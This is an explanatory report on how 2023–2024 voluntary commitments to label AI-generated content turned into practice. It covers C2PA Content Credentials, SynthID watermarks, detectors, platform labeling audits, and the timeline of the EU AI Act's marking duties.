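# How voluntary commitments on labeling AI content turned into deployed practice

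## What labeling AI content involves, from generator to viewer

Labeling AI content means telling people that an AI system made or changed an image, video, recording or piece of writing. It became a public policy issue when generators began to produce images and voices that pass for real ones. On 21 July 2023, seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted voluntary safeguards that the Biden administration had brokered, according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records a promise to build mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. AI companies have since built much of the technology for labeling, social media services have promised to use it, and the European Union has turned part of the promise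 into law. Whether a viewer learns that content came from an AI depends on several companies doing their parts in sequence.

### Marks, labels and detectors

People use "labeling" for two different acts. Marking puts a machine-readable signal in or on a file, indicating that AI made or changed it. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. A marked file may reach viewers without a label, and a platform can label an unmarked file, for instance because the uploader disclosed the use of AI. OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, did both. Each clip had a visible logo and a machine-readable record of its origin, as Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) describes. The logo is a label, although people usually call it a visible watermark. Within a week of the release, tutorials on removing the logo had appeared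 on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok.

Companies mark files in two main ways. One is signed metadata, which is information about a file's origin that is attached to the file and has a cryptographic signature to reveal tampering. The leading open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose founding announcement, C2PA (2021), set the aim of letting people "trace the origin and evolution of a piece of media". Signed metadata in this format is publicly known as Content Credentials. It can hold a lot of detail but is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. Such losses are generally called metadata stripping.

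An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the content's pixels, sound or word choices, which software can detect but people do not notice. The most widely adopted family is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs now also use. In the image version, one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and a matching network looks for it later (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). The pattern is meant to survive cropping, compression and screenshots, but it holds far less information than signed metadata can.

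A detector is a tool that checks a file for a company's marks and reports whether that company's AI made it. A positive result is informative, but a negative one shows very little, because the file may have lost its marks or come from an older model that added none or from another company's system, as OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns developers. Detectors also reached the public late. Google used one for SynthID internally for several years before giving a version to journalists and early testers in 2025, then released it widely through its Gemini assistant, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Even a perfect detector helps only people who already doubt a file and take the trouble to check it. Labels also reach people who had no doubts, which makes the platforms that display them so important.

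### The steps a label depends on

A platform, in this context, is a service such as Instagram or YouTube that shows people what others have uploaded. For a mark to end in a label that does its job there, five things have to happen in order:

1. The generator marks the file.
2. The mark survives editing, saving and upload.
3. The platform reads the mark.
4. The platform shows a label.
5. The viewer notices the label.

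Each of these has failed in practice, often without any intent to deceive. A company may mark the output of one product but not that of another. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Ordinary handling can also remove marks. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services rely on, as did cropping it.

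A platform may still miss a mark that arrives intact, because companies write the same information in different places. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news industry's metadata standards body, IPTC, traces several missing labels to this cause. Meta's image generator recorded the AI origin in an ordinary photo-metadata field, while OpenAI and Google recorded it inside Content Credentials. Instagram appeared to check only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the Content Credentials, so each missed valid marks stored in the other place.

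A platform can read a mark without showing viewers a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. When a label does appear, it may be placed where few people look. The research group AI Forensics found that uploaders' own disclosures on TikTok were often buried in long strings of hashtags and description text.

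Responsibility for these steps is also spread out. The AI company controls the marking. Whether the marks survive depends on the user, editing software and the platform's processing of uploads. The platform alone decides whether to read marks and what to display. The EU AI Act divides duties somewhat differently. Article 50 requires a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to mark what the system generates. A deployer, which uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must label deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and certain texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code, the EU labeling code, that companies can follow to meet these duties. A platform that only shows other people's uploads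 is not necessarily a provider or deployer of the systems that made them.

### Why small losses add up

Each step works only on what the previous step let through, so the success rates multiply. Take some invented rates, chosen purely for illustration. Generators mark 90% of AI files, 60% of those marks survive upload, and platforms turn 70% of the surviving marks into a label:

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.378

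Of 1,000 AI files, 900 start with a mark, 540 still have it when the platform checks, and 378 get a label. That is about 38%, although each step succeeds at least 60% of the time. If only half of viewers notice a label when there is one, someone viewing an AI file notices a label about 19% of the time.

With the same invented figures, improving survival helps more than improving marking. Perfect marking by every generator would raise the share of labeled files only to 42%, because the later losses remain. Raising survival from 60% to 90% would raise it to about 57%. One way to raise survival is to give each file an invisible watermark as well as signed metadata. If the watermark survives 90% of uploads and the two marks fail independently, at least one survives in 96% of cases, and the share of labeled files rises to about 60%. But this holds only if platforms look for both. A platform that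 reads metadata and ignores watermarks would still label only 38% of files.

The arithmetic leaves out labels that do not start from a mark, such as those that uploaders request, which would add to the total. It also treats failures as evenly spread across files, when on real platforms they cluster in particular pairings of generator and platform. In the tests that IPTC analyzed, LinkedIn recognized all the content from OpenAI and Google and none from Meta. An average of such results may not match the result for any one generator and platform.

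### How a company can keep its promise and the viewer still see nothing

In an October 2025 test, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, including the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, and seven gave viewers no sign that the video was synthetic. YouTube added a disclosure, but it didn't mention AI and was in the description, where viewers had to click to see it.

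OpenAI had said it would attach Content Credentials to Sora videos, and it did so for this file. It did not control any later step. The YouTube result also shows that stripping a mark is separate from acting on it. A platform can read the metadata when a file arrives, show a label, and then discard the metadata. Viewers see the label, but nobody who later downloads the clip can check where it came from.

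Platforms, like AI companies, can keep their commitments while viewers see no label. A platform that labels every file arriving with Content Credentials has kept its commitment, but it will show nothing on a video that lost its credentials before upload. A legal duty to mark files doesn't close this gap by itself. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully comply with the marking rule in Article 50 while a friend who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. In a POLITICO article summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge concludes that providers will have to work with platforms if anyone is to see the marks.

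### From pledge to working feature

The claim that a company labels AI content can mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement about how well the industry has done comes from confusing them.

A pledge is a statement of intent, and its text is evidence only of what a company promised to do. The White House commitment of 2023, for example, set no delivery date for the marking systems and no success rate they had to reach.

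An announced feature is more definite, since the company describes a particular product, but few people or none may have it yet. SynthID, for example, began in August 2023 as a trial for a limited group of Google's cloud customers. A single announcement can cover both available and planned features. In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced that SynthID checks were expanding to Search that day and that checks of Content Credentials would come to Search and Chrome in "the coming months".

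Marking AI content by default matters because people who want to deceive will not opt in, and most other people never change a setting. According to OpenAI's help pages, images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API now all carry both Content Credentials and SynthID. Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos is good evidence of marking on an enormous scale, but it does not show how many of those files reached a viewer with a label.

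A feature that works when tested has passed a check in which someone put ordinary files through it and counted the results. Claire Wardle, a communication researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working". In March 2026, Indicator audited five platforms that had promised labels and found that even the best one missed a third of the AI content posted to it. Indicator also reported that four of the five had improved since October 2025, so a test result means little without its date.

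### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

Less than six years separate the founding of C2PA from the end of the EU's grace period for marking.

- 22 February 2021: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA.
- January 2022: C2PA released its technical specification.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies made the voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 29 August 2023: Google DeepMind announced SynthID for images, a date given by Rijo.
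- 2024: OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from its generator DALL·E 3.
- February 2024: Meta publicly backed labels for photorealistic AI images, one of several platform promises that Indicator dates to that year.
- May 2024: Google extended SynthID to text and video.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.
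- May 2025: Google launched a SynthID detector portal.
- September 2025: China began requiring platforms to review and label AI content, as Indicator noted.
- 30 September 2025: OpenAI released the Sora app.
- October 2025: Indicator ran its first audit of platform labels, and The Washington Post tested eight platforms with a Sora video.
- March 2026: Indicator published its second audit.
- 19 May 2026: OpenAI added SynthID to its images and opened a public detector.
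- 10 June 2026: The European Commission published the final EU labeling code.
- 27 July 2026: An amending law gave systems already on the market extra time to start marking, as set out in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).
- 31 July 2026: OpenAI extended SynthID to audio.
- 2 August 2026: Article 50 began to apply, with immediate marking duties for newly launched systems.
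- August 2026: Anthropic announced a watermark for text from future Claude models, as Uuk reported.
- 5 October 2026: OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU.
- 2 December 2026: The grace period for older systems ended, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

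## What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The labeling promise of July 2023 is one paragraph in a three-page document. It is the fifth of eight commitments, alongside others on security testing, cybersecurity and research into social risks. News reports and the White House's own summaries made it sound larger than its wording supports.

### The fifth commitment, clause by clause

In the paragraph's heading, the companies commit to "develop and deploy mechanisms" that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The word "deploy" does not appear in the body, as the White House published it, where the companies agree to "develop robust mechanisms", "develop tools or APIs" for checking content, and work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate". A company can develop a mechanism without turning it on in every product, and it can sit on a standards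 committee for years before anything reaches users.

A promise to enable users to understand whether content is AI-generated is also weaker than a promise to tell them. When the White House announced a second group of signatories in September 2023, it summarized the commitment as a promise to "ensure that users know when content is AI-generated". A mark that people can find only with special software arguably meets the original wording, but only a label that viewers notice would meet the summary.

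The companies could use "provenance and/or watermarking systems", so either method was enough. Provenance data records where a file came from, usually in signed metadata, which is easily lost, yet a company could rely on it alone. The system had to be "robust", but nobody specified which edits a mark should survive. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but it did not have to identify the user.

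Each company promised to build tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can use a service) to determine only whether a piece of content came from its own system. Someone with a suspicious picture would have to try one company's tool after another. The companies did not promise to open these tools to the public, so a detector available only to selected partners would satisfy the wording.

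The promise exempted content "readily distinguishable from reality", which would presumably include an obvious cartoon, and content designed to be recognizable as the work of a company's own AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It did not cover text at all, so a company could leave its chatbot's writing unmarked without breaking any promise made in 2023. Many reporters overlooked this. A Reuters story carried by The Tribune described a system to watermark "all forms of content", including text, and DW's *AI* (2023) also included text. *Watermarking text?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, presented a similar report from Ars Technica alongside the White House fact sheet. The confusion probably arose because the White House's summaries used the word "content" without qualification.

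The paragraph also sets no deadline or success rate and names no auditor. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out at the time that the commitments as a whole did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. According to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients acknowledged that no recourse was defined but said the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify whose regulations would count.

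### Signatories and the models they had in mind

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

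The July text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". For images, the reference point was DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had released in 2022. Read literally, this exempted every image generator, existing or future, that was no more powerful than DALL·E 2. The labeling promise also covered only systems introduced after the company had developed its watermarking system, so the longer a company took to develop one, the more of its products were exempt.

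The labeling paragraph stayed the same in September, but the scope changed. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares new models with the signatory's own most advanced model. If a company with a mediocre image generator released a better one that still trailed the leaders, the September text would cover the new generator, which the July text would have exempted. Under both texts, a small, cheap model released alongside a flagship could fall outside the commitments, although a small model can make a convincing fake. The September text also dropped the separate reference point for images, which left it unclear how a company with both text and image models should decide which was its "most advanced".

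Wang and colleagues found that only eight signatories, half of the total, developed models with audio or visual output. They found that many of the others satisfied the labeling commitment "vacuously", because they had little to label.

Some important image generators came from companies that never signed. The 16 signatories do not include Midjourney, one of the best-known, xAI, whose chatbot Grok makes images, or Black Forest Labs, a German company founded in 2024 that develops the FLUX image models. xAI did accept a version of the promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and others. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the heading of the White House commitment almost word for word, but omits the references to provenance and watermarking. The Seoul version also applies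 only to highly capable general-purpose AI, so it may not cover models that only make images.

### The Munich accord brings in the platforms

All of these promises concerned the companies that make AI systems, and none obliged a social media service to read a mark or show a label. That changed on 16 February 2024, when technology companies signed an accord on elections at the Munich Security Conference. Eight companies announced it there and twelve more signed, including Elon Musk's X, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The list later grew to 27 and included Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and Google, as well as developers such as OpenAI and Stability AI, but again not Midjourney.

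The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) was narrower in subject than the White House commitments. It covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It excludes research demonstrations and models intended mainly for business customers.

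Within those limits, the accord connected more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Developers would work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic content, using methods such as C2PA metadata or SynthID watermarks. Platforms would seek to detect deceptive election content, for instance by reading identifiers that AI companies had attached or letting uploaders disclose their use of AI. They might then add context to show viewers that AI had made or manipulated the content.

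The companies qualified nearly all of these steps. They said they would be "working toward" marking content "as appropriate" and "seeking to" detect and address deceptive content. Platforms "may" add context to such material where they could detect it. A platform that tried a detection method, found little and labeled nothing could still claim to have kept its promise. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

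Unlike the White House commitments, which gave no date, the accord gave an end date, with companies committing to these steps "through 2024". CyberScoop reported that by May of that year, policymakers and researchers were warning that they had seen too little concrete action. In its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026), the election-security group Verified Voting was still asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

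The accord gave outsiders a basis for questioning companies. On 14 May 2024, Senator Mark Warner wrote to Google about its implementation of the accord. One of his questions was whether Google's license terms required other companies to mark content when they built its generators into their own products. In reply, Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, listed the consumer services that used SynthID and described a YouTube rule, in force since mid-March, that required uploaders to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. YouTube put the label in the expanded description for most videos, and added a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive topics such as elections. The answer to Warner's question about other companies' products did not mention license terms.

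### What the platforms said they would label

Several platforms made promises in 2024 that went beyond elections. Meta's came first, ten days before the Munich accord. It said it would label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that it identified as AI-generated, using metadata from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock, according to Axios' *Facebook, Instagram posts with AI-generated images will be labeled, Meta says* (2024). Meta thus hoped to read marks from Midjourney, which had not signed the White House commitments and had never promised to add them.

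When Meta announced its automatic labels, it expected to introduce them in the "coming months". For photorealistic video and realistic audio, it planned to rely on uploaders, who would have to disclose when content was digitally created or altered or risk penalties. Meta was also working on classifiers, which estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, to catch files with no marks.

Meta was under pressure from its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions. The board had just criticized Meta's policy on manipulated media as "incoherent" in a case about an edited video of President Biden. The labels began to appear in May 2024, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). During 29 days in October 2024, users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. These figures show that Meta deployed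 labels at large scale, but not what share of AI content it detected, because they include content that uploaders disclosed themselves and Meta gave no estimate of how much AI content went unlabeled.

TikTok announced on 9 May 2024 that it would automatically label AI-generated content using Content Credentials, the first social media company to do so, according to Fortune (2024). LinkedIn announced the same month that it would put a small C2PA tag in the corner of images, and that users could tap the tag for details. Indicator quoted LinkedIn executive Patrick Corrigan describing the goal as a service where "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". LinkedIn also cautioned that it was "not yet possible to identify and label all AI-generated content", according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*. The two statements are compatible, but a user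 who heard only the goal would expect much more than the feature could deliver.

In September 2024, Google vice president Richardson (2024) promised in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that people could use a Search feature, "About this image", to see whether AI had created or edited an image, if the image contained C2PA metadata. Users have to open this feature themselves, so it does not serve as a label. Google's advertising systems would also begin using the metadata to help enforce its policies. Google was only "exploring" how to show C2PA information on YouTube, for footage captured with a camera. Richardson also said Google was continuing to make progress on its White House commitments.

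### The federal government's part

The Biden administration had presented the voluntary commitments as a "bridge to government action" and was already preparing an executive order when it announced the second group of companies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its provisions on synthetic content assigned tasks to federal agencies but did not require AI companies to label content. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods for authenticating content, tracking its origin, and labeling and detecting synthetic material. It then had to develop guidance on the existing tools and practices. After that, the White House budget office would instruct agencies on labeling and authenticating the government's own digital content.

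The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. The report surveys techniques, including watermarks, metadata and detectors, and contains no requirements for companies. Under the order's timetable, the budget office's instructions were not due until about mid-2025.

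President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. As Wang and colleagues point out, the revocation did not undo the companies' pledges. But the administration that had collected the pledges and spoken of using every means to enforce them had left office. Even before then, the White House had created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their pledges.

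### Turning the promises into questions

To judge whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments, Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Four were about labeling, and they covered marking audio, marking visual content, tools for checking content, and work with others on a technical framework. The researchers relied on the companies' own published documents, so a company could earn a point without anyone testing its product. Some of the questions below are stricter, because someone could answer them by trying the products.

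| Promise | Who made it | Checkable question |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and deploy marking for audio and visual content | White House signatories, 2023–24 | Does each image, video and audio generator mark its output by default? |
| Make the marking "robust" | White House signatories | What share of marks can software still read after cropping, a screenshot or an upload? |
| Identify the service or model in the mark | White House signatories | Does the mark name the generator that made the file? |
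| Develop tools or APIs for checking content | White House signatories | Is there a public detector, and how often does it recognize the company's own files? |
| Work with others on a technical framework | White House signatories | Can another company's software read the marks? |
| Work toward marking realistic content | Munich signatories that develop AI, February 2024 | Did their consumer generators mark realistic output by the end of 2024? |
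| Seek to detect and address deceptive election content | Munich signatories that run platforms | Did the platform read other companies' marks and show viewers a notice? |
| Label images from six named companies' generators | Meta, February 2024 | Does an ordinary image from each of the six get a label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads? |
| Label AI content automatically through Content Credentials | TikTok, May 2024 | Does a video made elsewhere get a label if its credentials are intact? |
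| Show a C2PA tag on AI-generated content | LinkedIn, May 2024 | Does the tag appear, and does tapping it show the file's origin? |
| Show AI origin in "About this image" | Google, September 2024 | Does the feature report AI origin for an image with C2PA metadata? |

The platforms' promises are easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because the platforms named specific products and sources of metadata. Indicator could therefore post AI content to five platforms and count the labels. In its first audit, only about a third of the posts were labeled.

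### Why vague wording had defenders

Loose wording helped companies agree quickly. Vice President Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and all four companies had signed by 21 July. The EU's marking rule, by comparison, began to apply two years after the AI Act entered into force. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* considered the commitments a good first step because companies could agree to them quickly and policymakers could watch prototypes of possible rules in action.

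Letting companies choose their method probably helped too. Microsoft had co-founded C2PA, and Google was about to launch SynthID. Requiring only one of the two techniques would have favored some signatories over others, and nobody had yet shown which would work better across the internet.

A joint promise can also solve a problem that one company cannot. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained a week after the announcement that a business using AI to write marketing copy may not want readers to know, so a developer that watermarks its output risks losing that customer to one that does not. The risk shrinks if the leading developers all watermark. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, Ng (2023) considered most of the commitments too vague for companies to fail to meet but called the watermarking commitment "concrete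 and actionable". He proposed checking after three or six months which companies had built a robust watermark, which had built one that was easy to get around, and which had built nothing.

A company with an easily evaded watermark could still claim to have complied. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that another White House commitment, on rewards for people who report flaws, had the same problem. Its wording was so loose, he said, that a program excluding many problems with the models themselves "arguably complies". Two researchers on Wang's team independently scored the 16 companies on all 30 indicators and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. The team names the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core reason.

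Ng was right that people can test a labeling promise more easily than a promise to advance privacy, but a test needs a date and a standard to meet, and the companies gave neither. The case for flexibility is strong for the choice of technique, which was unsettled in 2023. It is much weaker for deadlines and public reporting, which would still have let each company choose its own technique. Leading companies did accept a deadline for a different promise. In Seoul, ten months after the first White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, but the labeling promise in the same document had no date.

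## Signed metadata and the C2PA standard

The White House commitments let companies use provenance data, watermarks or both. For provenance, several of the largest signatories turned to a standard that C2PA had published a year and a half before the commitments. Its Content Credentials grew out of work on proving that news pictures and recordings were genuine, where the people who make a file want the record of its origin to stay attached. Marking AI content is harder because some people who share fakes would prefer to have that record removed.

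### How software writes a credential

A Content Credential is a package of signed statements about a file, usually stored inside the file itself. Engineers call it a manifest. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, defines its parts, which software assembles in four steps:

1. It writes statements, called assertions, about how the file came to be, such as which tool made it and what edits followed. If an AI system did the work, a field named "digitalSourceType" records that.
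2. It computes a hash, which is a number of fixed length calculated from the content.
3. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim.
4. It signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest.

The hash ties the statements to one file. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10^77 possible results, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same result. C2PA explains that the software also hashes the statements and combines those hashes into further hashes before signing. A single signature therefore protects both the picture and the statements about it.

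The software signs with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate links that key to a named organization. These are X.509 certificates, the type websites use to prove their identity. C2PA (2025) says it builds on existing standards like this one to make adoption easier. The signer is normally the company that made the software or camera, not the person using it, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification for people who want to add their names. A picture made in ChatGPT therefore has OpenAI's signature, and the user's name isn't required.

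### How software checks it

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Microsoft, describes three tests that software runs to check a credential. The software validates the signature, looks for the signer on a trust list, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. The signature check fails if someone has rewritten the manifest's statements, and the hashes differ if someone has changed the picture.

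The trust list guards against impersonation, which cryptography alone can't prevent. Anyone can create a pair of keys, make a certificate in OpenAI's name and sign a file with it. The signature would be mathematically valid, and only the certificate's absence from the list would show that it was fake. Someone therefore has to decide who belongs on the list.

For more than two years after the White House pledges, that arrangement was provisional. An interim trust list served early adopters until it was frozen on 1 January 2026, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials. During 2025, C2PA planned for its own checking site to keep accepting signers from the interim list, with a disclaimer that they used an older trust model. The permanent list depends on a conformance program that began in 2025. The initiative's *Raising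 the bar for trust* describes how the program tests whether products create, sign, read and protect manifests correctly.

Certificates can also expire while pictures signed with them are still in circulation. To address this, a signer can send a hash to an independent time-stamping service, which returns a signed record of the time. Software can use that record to confirm, even after the certificate expires, that it was valid when the signer used it.

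### One image, from generator to feed

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. OpenAI's software makes the picture, writes an assertion that an AI model created it, adds the hash and signs the manifest. The user opens the file in Photoshop with Content Credentials switched on, removes a parked car and exports the result.

Painting out the car changes the picture, so OpenAI's hash no longer matches it. On export, Photoshop adds a single new manifest with a new hash and Adobe's signature. This manifest lists the original picture as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for material that went into a file. C2PA advises against adding a manifest for every small change, because signing takes effort and a file with fewer manifests is easier to check.

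Anyone who receives the edited picture can fully verify Photoshop's manifest but can't repeat the hash check on OpenAI's, because the original pixels are gone. Photoshop ran that check and recorded the result when the user imported the picture. Later viewers must rely on that record, so the reliability of a long editing history depends on every program that contributed to it.

If the user had instead cropped the picture in an app that ignores C2PA, the app might have kept the old manifest, whose hash would no longer match, or dropped it. If the user then took the cropped file back to Photoshop, they would get a valid new manifest with no record of the crop. C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the missing step.

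Social media services commonly shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, which changes the hash again, so a copied manifest would no longer be valid. The platform would have to sign a new manifest covering its own changes, as Photoshop did. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this and let users download the full manifest. In the October 2025 test by The Washington Post, none of the eight platforms kept the credentials or let viewers inspect them.

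### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows that a particular signer made certain statements about a file and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since, but it doesn't show that the statements are true. C2PA acknowledges this and describes the standard as a way to establish a file's history, which people can weigh along with what they know about the signer.

How far a signed statement can be trusted depends partly on where it was signed. A company that generates and signs pictures on its own servers controls the whole process. On a personal computer, the owner can alter the program that writes the statements or make it sign something false. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and can report whether someone has modified the signing software. Young and colleagues warn that signing on ordinary computers will produce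 some misleading credentials, including real pictures marked as synthetic, and could damage the reputation of credentials signed more securely.

An attacker can deceive viewers with accurate metadata. In one attack the Microsoft team describes, someone uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a real news photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces that record to a bare "AI" notice, the genuine photograph looks fake. Showing where the edit was, next to a thumbnail of the original, would let viewers see how little had changed.

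In the reverse attack, an attacker strips the marks from an AI picture, takes a screen capture of it and signs the capture as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The file passes all three tests until someone reports the theft and the managers of the trust list act on it.

A missing credential doesn't show whether AI made a file, because credentials are easily lost or never added, and most genuine photographs lack them too. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create two tiers of media. Young and colleagues expect that people may still treat media without credentials as less trustworthy as credentials become common. That would be unfair to witnesses who film abuses without a camera that adds credentials, and it would give governments another excuse to dismiss the witnesses' footage.

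### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA accepts that metadata is easy to strip. Its remedy, which it calls durable Content Credentials, is to keep a copy of the manifest online and make that copy findable from the picture itself. One way is an invisible watermark containing a reference number. The other is a fingerprint, a rough summary of how the picture looks. Unlike the exact hash, a fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file, so software can compare it with a database of earlier ones.

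The Microsoft team examined how well this would work under favorable conditions, in which a company signs its files online and stores a manifest, watermark reference and fingerprint for each. They listed 60 combinations of results that the checks could return after various attacks and errors. Twenty of these gave high confidence in the file's history. In 16 of the 20, a valid manifest was still attached to the file. In the other four, the watermark was used to recover a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

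An exact match is possible if someone has removed only the metadata. Screenshots and recompressed uploads, which are among the most common causes of metadata loss, also change the image data, so they rule out an exact match. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but that manifest describes an earlier version of the picture. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that they clearly separate any others.

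This caution makes more sense for proving that a photograph is authentic than for labeling AI content. A wholly AI-generated picture is still AI-generated after Instagram shrinks it, and a recovered manifest could support a label saying so. But the real photograph with a trivial AI edit would also lead back to a manifest, and a careless label would mislead people about it. A platform could reduce this risk by reading the manifest's details instead of treating any AI mark as proof that the whole picture is synthetic.

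Fingerprints are less reliable because one can match several pictures, or the wrong one. The Microsoft team recommends human review, which is practical for an investigator with one suspicious file but not for a platform receiving millions. Both methods also need someone to run the store of manifests, and it is still undecided whether this should be one central collection or many connected ones. Neither method helps with a picture from an open-source model if the user never added a mark.

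### From newsroom project to industry standard

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* dates the company's first prototype to 2019, four years before the White House pledges. Microsoft's researchers wanted to show that news reports and videos from a trusted source had reached the public unaltered. Disclosing AI-generated content later became one of the C2PA standard's uses.

In 2023 the standard was attractive to a company that had just promised to develop a marking system and work with standards bodies. It was open and free to license, and two of the signatories, Adobe and Microsoft, had helped found C2PA. By joining, a company could also show some progress on working with standards bodies before it had marked any files.

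Google joined C2PA's steering committee, which guides the standard's development, on 8 February 2024, as C2PA announced. OpenAI joined the committee that May, the same week TikTok became a member, according to the newsletter Blurred Reality's *C2PA is taking off with TikTok + OpenAI*. Meta followed on 5 September, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). Amazon is also a member, according to Wikipedia's *Content Credentials*.

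These dates are a poor guide to when C2PA features reached users. Google announced on 10 September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones support C2PA directly, according to Gadget Hacks' *Google Pixel 10 Adds C2PA Support to Fight AI Fakes* (2025). It had joined the steering committee 19 months earlier. TikTok began labeling AI content from Content Credentials when it joined in May 2024, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers*, but it didn't get a steering committee seat until July 2026. TikTok announced the seat on 10 July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), and C2PA (2026) announced it on 27 July.

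Camera makers have been a more natural fit, because their customers often want to prove that a picture is real. Sony's PXW-Z300, in July 2025, was the first camcorder to support C2PA for video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. For generators, the record is more mixed:

| Product | Did it attach Content Credentials? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generators | Yes, starting with DALL·E 3 in 2024 | OpenAI |
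| Sora app | Yes, in October 2025 | The Washington Post |
| Sora for software developers | No, in October 2025 | The Washington Post |
| Google's image and video generators | Yes, more consistently in March 2026 than in October 2025 | Indicator |
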